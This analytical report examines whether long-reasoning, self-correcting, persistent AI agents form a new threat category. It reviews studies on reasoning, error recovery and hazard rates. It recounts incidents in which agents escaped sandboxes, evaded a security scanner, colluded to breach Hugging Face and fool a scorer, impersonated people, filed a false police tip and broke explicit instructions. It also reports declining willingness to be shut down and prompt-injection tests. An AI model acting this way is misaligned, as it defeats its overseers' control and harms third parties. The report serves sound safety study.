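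incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Researchers tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, the longer the models had reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures were. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

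A model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes. If its total error falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while its variance rises from 0.05 to 0.06, its incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, scores improved, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. As in the work on inverse scaling, longer reasoning did less harm when researchers asked for it than when it arose on its own.

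Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, many failures of long-reasoning models would count as ordinary malfunctions. But their tasks mostly had a clear right answer that matched what the researchers wanted. They warn that consistent errors could dominate when developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective. An agent that reliably cheats on its tests would be an example.

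Long reasoning also fills the context window, and models often overlook a relevant fact when a lot of other text surrounds it. Reasoning can partly make up for this. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a small Qwen model answered questions that required combining facts from several documents, with misleading documents mixed in. It coped better with reasoning switched on, but it produced about six times as many output tokens. This result is for long inputs and may not apply to an agent that has worked for ten hours, whose context window is full of its own earlier steps, including mistaken ones.

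### Whether longer reasoning makes a model safer

Gema and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about their attitudes, such as whether they would be okay with being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers indicating willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for R1. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the only consistent decline of this kind, and results on most other safety questions were flat or noisy. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do if someone tried to turn it off. In its longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference it described was real or simulated.

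The most encouraging result is that more reasoning time can make a model more resistant to attack. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42 to an arithmetic problem, using a passage that the model was supposed to ignore. In another, the attacker planted instructions on a web page that the model was reading. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against these particular attacks. The researchers also devised attacks that try to remove this protection by making a model think less.

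Results were worse where the rules were vague. Attackers who wanted help with something harmful often found wording for which an answer did not clearly break OpenAI's policy, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who rules better with more time to think, and the policy to the law. They left the task of writing good policies to others.

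Later comparisons, which mostly switch reasoning on or off within one model, disagree with one another:

- *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made the smallest Qwen-3 model riskier and the middle-sized ones safer, but made the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier again because its unsafe answers became more usable.
- *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) covers four fairly small models. With reasoning on, three of them tended to comply too readily with harmful requests, while the fourth leaned towards refusing harmless ones. None consistently improved on both counts.
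- *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that every model tested was better at spotting malicious prompts with reasoning off. The reasoning budgets were small, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models.

The studies' results probably conflict partly because their tasks differ. A model told to ignore a marked passage can use extra steps to check whether it has done so, while one deciding whether a chemistry question is innocent may have nothing further to check. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* offers some support for this explanation, since the decision to answer or refuse had usually settled by the time the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, and the rest mostly justified that decision. The studies also differ in their models and reasoning budgets, so they don't justify assuming that a model that behaves well with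 little reasoning will behave at least as well with a lot. Readable reasoning can also help people supervise a model, although OpenAI reports that this benefit has weakened in GPT-6 Astra.

### How far the premise holds

The same weights can do more with a larger reasoning budget, as Astra did on problem 1, but only within limits set by training. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models could productively use reasoning about 30 times longer than their predecessors, and that this accounted for most of their gain. Epoch AI agrees with him that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute would have achieved before. More reasoning time therefore helps models that have learned to use it, on tasks where they already have some small chance of success.

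Dangerous tasks differ in how well they meet the second condition and in how easily anyone can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server finds out almost at once whether an attempt worked, so tests of cyberattack skill at different token budgets are the most direct evidence for the premise. Someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious gets a plausible text but can't check it without a laboratory, and a thousand more texts would not help much with choosing the right one. Extra compute should therefore add more to the danger from hacking than from biology, unless reasoning also makes individual answers more reliable.

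The steady, roughly logarithmic gains show little sign of an unpredicted jump, but they weaken one safeguard, the finding that a model lacks some dangerous ability. An evaluator who had stopped Astra at $300 would have concluded that it could not settle problem 1, when another $105 was enough. Such a finding should state the budget used in the test, and it is weak evidence of what the model could do for an attacker who can spend ten times as much.

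## How self-correction changes success on long tasks

An agent that can't repair its mistakes has to get every step right, so it will fail a long enough task even if it is very reliable at each one. The second premise in the case for a new threat category is that self-correction changes this. Repair might only delay failure, so that the agent's chances still decline in the same pattern over longer tasks, which would be a change of degree. Or the risk of failure might shrink as a task goes on, so that length is no longer much of an obstacle, which would be closer to a change of kind.

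### How errors add up

Suppose a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes the task with probability p^N. At p = 0.99 this falls below one half at 69 steps. More generally, with q = 1 − p as the chance of an error at each step, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time is about

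ln 2 / q

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests can hide progress. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a single-step test, but it increases the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

Their formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself. Now let it catch and undo a fraction c of its errors before they do any damage. Only the remaining errors ruin the task, so the chance of a fatal one at each step is q(1 − c), and the half-success length becomes about

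ln 2 / (q(1 − c))

This is an illustrative derivation, not a published model of agents. With one error in every hundred steps it gives:

| Share of errors repaired (c) | Half-success length |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 69 steps |
| 0.5 | 139 steps |
| 0.9 | 693 steps |
| 0.99 | about 6,930 steps |

Self-correction helps most when a model already repairs most of its errors. Raising the repair rate from zero to 50% doubles the length of the tasks it can complete, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies that length by ten.

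Under this formula, self-correction changes success only in degree, because it has the same effect as a lower error rate. An agent that errs once in a hundred steps and repairs 90% of its errors has the same chance of success as one that errs once in a thousand steps and repairs nothing. For both agents, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64% and 50% becomes 25%. Self-correction would change that pattern only if the agent repaired every error (c = 1) or if c kept rising during the task.

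The agent that relies on repair makes ten times as many errors as the other, and some of them have effects it can't undo, such as an email to the wrong customer. Repair can also cause harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents lost the confirmation of an action that had gone through. When they simply tried again, they duplicated the effect in 53% of trials, which for a payment would mean charging the customer twice.

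### Errors that linger

Many errors go unrepaired for a while without immediately ruining the task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, because it falsely believed that Alex had received the question.

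Their three-state model represents this delay. At each step an agent is in one of these states:

- Clean: it has no uncorrected error. It moves to the contaminated state with probability q.
- Contaminated: there is an error in its plans, notes or beliefs, but it could still recover. It returns to the clean state with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.
- Failed: it can no longer recover.

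For illustration, Wang and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05. If the agent never recovers (r = 0), it has about a 10% chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps and about a 5% chance of being clean at the end. Raising r to 0.25 increases both chances to about 60%, although a clean agent still makes errors at the same rate.

The repair formula approximates this model. A contaminated agent eventually recovers or fails, and it recovers with probability r / (r + b), which is 83% for these numbers. Setting c to this value in the formula gives a half-success length of about 140 steps, compared with about 150 in the full model.

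In the three-state model, the risk of failure can also rise during a task even though the agent gets no worse. A clean agent can't fail at its first step because it has to become contaminated first. As the run goes on, it becomes more likely to be carrying an error, and so more likely to fail at the next step. Without recovery, the risk climbs towards 3% a step. With r at 0.25, it levels off after a few steps at a little under 0.5%. Faster recovery therefore lowers the risk and makes it level off sooner, but doesn't make it decline over the run.

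These probabilities are invented and stay fixed during a run, but in real agents an error may make the next one more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for an early coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may reflect harder edits, which are more likely to fail the first time.

### From failed self-review to trained repair

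Early research on self-correction was discouraging. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback could fail to improve it or even make it worse. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. On review, it corrects a quarter of its 20 wrong answers, gaining 5, but changes a tenth of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, losing 8. Its score falls to 77. To benefit from a review, the model has to recognise which answers are wrong.

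Researchers then tried to train this ability. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to 2015 work on an older problem. Models learn from text written by people but then have to continue their own text, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own output and rewards it for recovering from mistakes. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues used it to train self-correction directly. The usual training for reasoning models also rewards self-correction, but only indirectly.

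Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes mislead a model, using a task that required almost no thought. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 answering without reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

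The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the more it made at turn 100. Very large models without reasoning were almost perfectly accurate after a long, error-free history, but they still made more mistakes after a history full of them. One explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

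Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This does not show that they corrected themselves, because the researchers marked a turn as right if the model added the new number correctly to whatever total it had. A model could score perfectly while carrying a wrong total to the end. In the repair formula, reasoning stopped q from rising, but the experiment did not measure c. The software removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, which may be partly why old errors had so little influence.

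In a further test, models had to add as many numbers as possible in one turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors occurred at a constant rate, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5 rarely slipped or often slipped and then corrected itself.

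Errors within a single stretch of reasoning are harder to correct, at least for small models. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took contest mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly. They removed the stated answer from each solution, presented the rest as the model's first step, and let it continue. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 then reached the right answer 94.8% of the time. When the researchers changed the result inside that first step by 1 or 10, the figure fell to 28.5%. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. These models write phrases such as "Alternatively" that look like second-guessing, but they mostly failed to detect the altered number. Much larger models may do better.

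A failing test helps because it gives the agent information that its own reasoning left out. When a model rereads its work, it tends to repeat the assumption that caused the mistake. The agent that fixed the averaging function could have reread its code many times without finding the error, but the failed test showed that there was one and roughly where. A clear failure also reduces the harm shown in the arithmetic above, since the model has less reason to change answers that were right.

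Self-correction needs a clear error signal, though. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers inserted faults into the tools that agents were using. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. So an agent's repair rate depends partly on its environment. The same model may repair nearly every error in a software project with thorough tests, but far fewer in a job such as summarising contracts, where errors cause no visible failure.

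### How often agents recover

Researchers have only recently begun to measure directly how often working agents recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs and marked where each error began and whether the agent resolved it without outside help. Two AI models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. On tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs and browsers, the agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors. On a separate set of web tasks, they recovered from 32.8% of 201 errors.

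The web figure comes from a single agent built on GPT-5, and its records contain no screenshots. An error counted as repaired only if later feedback confirmed it, so the thinner record may account for some of the difference. The OSWorld runs allow a closer comparison between models. The error rates per run below follow from the counts that Duan and colleagues report:

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
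| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left about a third as many errors unrepaired. It made fewer errors and repaired a larger share of them, and the two improvements contributed about equally. On tasks where all three models made errors, it repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gap in repair rates doesn't come from easier tasks. But in the formula, a repair rate of 66% only triples the half-success length, compared with a tenfold gain at 90%.

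When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web, though the slowest recovery took 78. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the record shows no point at which the agent recognised its mistake. An agent might switch pointlessly between two product pages and then choose the right product. Because such cases count as recoveries, the headline figures may overstate agents' ability to diagnose errors.

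Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Partial recovery was therefore no better than none, as one would expect if a single remaining error often makes a task fail. Easier tasks probably produce errors that are easier to recover from, so these figures don't prove that recovery caused the successes. An agent that had already recovered from one error also recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of errors of a different type. It may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easy to recover from every time.

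Wang and colleagues found a bleaker picture when they analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which involved answering research questions. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so they soon got stuck again.

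This sample can't show how often agents recover from errors, because it contains only failed runs. In several of them, the agent repaired one real error before another caused the run to fail. Claude, an AI model, did all the annotation, and no human checked its consistency, though in 59% of the runs with an earlier human label, it placed the start of the trouble within one step of that label. Most of the systems are also older. Even so, the study identifies a weakness that better reasoning alone may not fix, since the agents often had the evidence they needed and didn't use it.

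### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Recovery rates don't show how the risk of failure changes over a long task. Statisticians describe that risk with a hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next moment if there has been no failure so far. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate because its chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on its age, which is why a radioactive substance has a half-life.

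Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task. He measured task length by the time a skilled person needs, as METR does for its time horizons. On this view, an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should then be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data.

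Ord took the constant rate as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That inference is weak because, under the repair formula, an agent that repairs a fixed 90% of its errors throughout a task also has a constant hazard rate, only a lower one. He had better grounds for suspecting that agents and people differ. Human success in METR's data was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant rate it would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, though the curve also combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

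In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds a number k that describes how the hazard rate changes with time. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant at 1 and rises above it. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had about 0.37. The table shows what these values mean for an agent or person with a given 50% horizon:

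| Value of k | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at the horizon | Success at ten times the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (constant rate) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

A lower k therefore helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes at a constant hazard rate, but less than a minute with k at 0.6. Ord also noted that k had changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard rate at every point in a task, but even if the rate does fall during a task, there was no sign that their better self-correction had made it fall faster.

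Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curve can't show whether the rate falls. The curve compares tasks of different lengths, and an agent finds some tasks much harder than others that take people equally long. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao works out its consequences.

An agent's hourly risk of failure can appear to fall on longer tasks even when it is constant within each task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half the tasks of every length, and a 40% chance on the other half. Its overall success rate is 65% on one-hour tasks, 24% on seven-hour tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks, so the risk appears to drop from 35% in the first hour to about 10% in the eighth. This happens because the agent fails almost all the hard tasks once they are long, so its successes at those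 lengths come almost entirely from the easy ones.

Zhao proves that this can happen for the kind of curve METR fits. When the curve falls gently enough, either a constant or a rising hazard rate could have produced it, provided that tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. More precise measurements of the same curve would not show which one did.

Under certain assumptions, running the same task twice would help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. An agent that attempts a two-hour task twice faces four hours of risk. If its hazard rate is constant on each task, the chance that both attempts succeed equals the chance that it completes a single four-hour task, which is 34% in the example. If the risk falls as a task goes on, succeeding at two short attempts is less likely than succeeding at one long one, because the agent has to get through the risky opening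 twice. If the risk rises, it is more likely, because the agent never reaches the riskier later hours. Researchers can therefore find the task length at which one attempt is as likely to succeed as two attempts at a shorter task, and check whether it is more or less than double the shorter length.

METR had published the results of individual runs, so Zhao could apply the test. For the most capable models, the matching length was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times the original, which points towards a rising hazard rate. The data did not show a falling rate for any model. In METR's older release, which includes OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, a statistical test ruled out a constant or falling average rate for all five of the most capable models. In the newer release, the stricter version of the test was possible for only five of the ten most capable models, and it ruled out a constant or falling average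 rate for three of them. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, it did so for none.

The test depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. It assumes that repeated runs are independent. If they share a fault, such as a broken server, the risk will wrongly seem to rise. It also assumes that the range of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that the overall curve has the shape METR gives it. Most importantly, it assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues. If long tasks are harder for agents than the human time suggests, the results would look the same even if nothing gets worse during a run. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who says AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Its negative conclusion is the stronger one, because it rests on a proof about the curve and needs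 few assumptions about METR's tasks.

### A change of degree, on present evidence

The weaker form of the second premise, that self-correction lets agents finish longer tasks, is true. Recovery rates on OSWorld suggest that self-correction contributed substantially to the difference between two Claude models released in the same year. There is no good evidence for the stronger form, that self-correction removes the special difficulty of long tasks. Ord's case for a falling hazard rate relied on curves that can't establish one, and Zhao's results are some evidence against it but aren't conclusive.

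In the formula, the length of task an agent can complete doubles every time the share of errors it fails to repair halves. If developers keep halving that share at regular intervals, task length will grow exponentially at a steady rate, much like the trend METR has measured for years, so self-correction doesn't imply an unpredicted jump. A defender who follows the trend should expect agents to complete longer harmful tasks too, and can lower capability thresholds accordingly.

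Self-correction matters for how people supervise agents. Someone who stops an agent at its first mistake will interrupt many runs that would have recovered within two or three steps. Waiting is reasonable while mistakes are easy to undo, but much less so once an agent can send payments or delete files. An agent also can't always tell a mistake from a restriction, because a mistyped command and a refused login can both return an error message. Trying something else fixes the mistyped command, but the same habit may lead the agent to look for a way around the refused login.

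## Unauthorised actions by persistent agents with tools

The third premise in the case for a new threat category is that long-running agents with tools keep trying other routes when blocked, some of them unauthorised. Several companies and a government laboratory reported such behaviour in 2026, so there is little doubt that it happens. It is less clear whether the cause lies in the models or in the conditions under which people ran them.

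### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and that staff were using internally under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

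In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work. Earlier models had apparently chosen the same wrong instruction, and their mistake had no effect only because they gave up when they found no way out of the sandbox. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already used the idea.

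Repeated attempts make an agent more likely to get past a barrier, provided the barrier has a gap, just as they make it more likely to solve a mathematics problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in a sandbox, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting out. An unchanged sandbox can therefore hold for years against models that give up quickly and then fail against a persistent one.

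OpenAI paused access to the model. Its existing evaluations had missed these failures, so it built new evaluations from them, trained the model further and added monitoring before it restored limited access. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When it trained the new model to remember instructions, the model stayed within its limits for longer.

That improvement helps only where the agent has lost track of a restriction. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to recover them from the computers running the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user in its comments that it was doing so. Better memory would not have prevented this, since the model had not lost track of the obstacle. OpenAI's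 report is good evidence that persistence can lead to unauthorised actions, but it describes a few such cases and gives no rates, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

### How acceptable steps add up

OpenAI says its controls missed some of this because they judged one action at a time, the weakness OWASP had warned about. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash deposits above $10,000. Someone who pays in $9,000 on each of several days to avoid the report commits an offence, although each deposit would be lawful on its own. A clerk who sees only one deposit has no reason to refuse it, because the pattern shows up only in the account's history.

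Nobody can list in advance all the harmful combinations of an agent's permitted actions. An agent with 50 kinds of permitted action has 2,500 possible two-step sequences and more than 300 million five-step ones, and nearly all of them are harmless.

OpenAI's new monitor therefore reads the whole trajectory. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but some users would rate at least two of them more seriously. In one, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines for no good reason. In another, it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop if the command had not timed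 out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that report, its investigators traced suspicious activity on the company's network to a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had broken in nine days earlier. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from 26 August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's report.

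The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method, but the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, roughly 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, gaining control of servers and copying some private data. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

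In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as one of their main motives. METR, however, thinks they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

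The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. METR found that they joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. Some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity unethical and left. One agent paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another posted "GO".

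Persistence on a task is therefore only part of the explanation. An agent working alone would have had no peer to mistake for an authority, and far fewer discoveries to build on. OpenAI trains some agents to cooperate, and believes the habit spread to settings where it was unwanted. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

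The amount of material weakens METR's account. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and expect there were others they didn't catch. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

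### The case for blaming the set-up

Much of the evidence points to how OpenAI ran the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, while agents with a solvable task mostly just worked on it.

The agents that drove the incident also used very large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI reports that some agents turned to riskier strategies as reasoning effort rose. The causation may be partly reversed, since an agent stuck on an impossible task keeps reasoning until its budget runs out. Still, a tight reasoning budget would have ended many of the runs before they reached Hugging Face.

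OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it applies to its products. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If the weights are the same, the danger depends heavily on the system around the model. OpenAI has an interest in this finding because it makes its products look safe. The remaining risk can also still matter at scale. If 5% of agents would misbehave in the test, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 out of 20,000 misbehaving.

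OpenAI already had software that read the reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet.

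The other incidents of 2026 share many of these conditions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. In October a research company, Trajectory Labs, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. It also told them repeatedly never to stop, so at least some of their persistence came from the prompt. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post relaying BleepingComputer's reporting, puts the number of agents at about 40. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the real problems, and some impersonated its staff. When the researchers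 moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some of the agents went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed three further actions by its agents. They sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and got data from a state website without paying. Submitting the form was the clearest breach of an instruction. Because the account is so brief, it is harder to judge whether a long struggle with an obstacle led to any of the three actions.

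Nobody knows how complete the list is. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. It rated two of them critical but discovered them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In November, California sued OpenAI. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state alleges that the company admitted at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits during an internal investigation. OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented. Even if the count is right, it is of little use for estimating how often this happens without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

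### Different models in the same conditions

If the set-up alone explained the misbehaviour, different models would misbehave about equally often in the same set-up. One comparison comes from the *Incident Report* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs altogether. It deliberately left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

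In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst episode involved open-source software. An agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a project, and it invented several people to press the maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

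Those totals exaggerate the difference, because many of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and Mythos 5 had more runs. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%). Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%), and both of its actions came from that run. If the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, a gap that wide would arise only about one time in fifty. But the runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them.

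The set-up was also faulty. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted area. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. If some models received the faulty prompts more often than others, that could account for part of the gap between them. The faulty prompts can't account for all of the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way despite having the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

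Other comparisons do not give a consistent ranking. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's count of attempts to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, either by acting outside the permitted scope or by breaking an explicit rule. AISI later ran GPT-6 Astra and two older models in a simulation with their cyber filters off, and Help Net Security gives the share of runs in which each model completed an unrequested attack on software outside the test. OpenAI based its own test on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond the authorised target. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, criticises OpenAI for omitting less favourable independent findings from its announcement of this result.

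| Comparison | Higher rate | Lower rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live test with open internet, share of runs | Claude Mythos 5: 21% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3% |
| Attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests, share of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| Completed attacks in a simulation, share of runs | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: none |
| Going beyond the authorised target, share of cases | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

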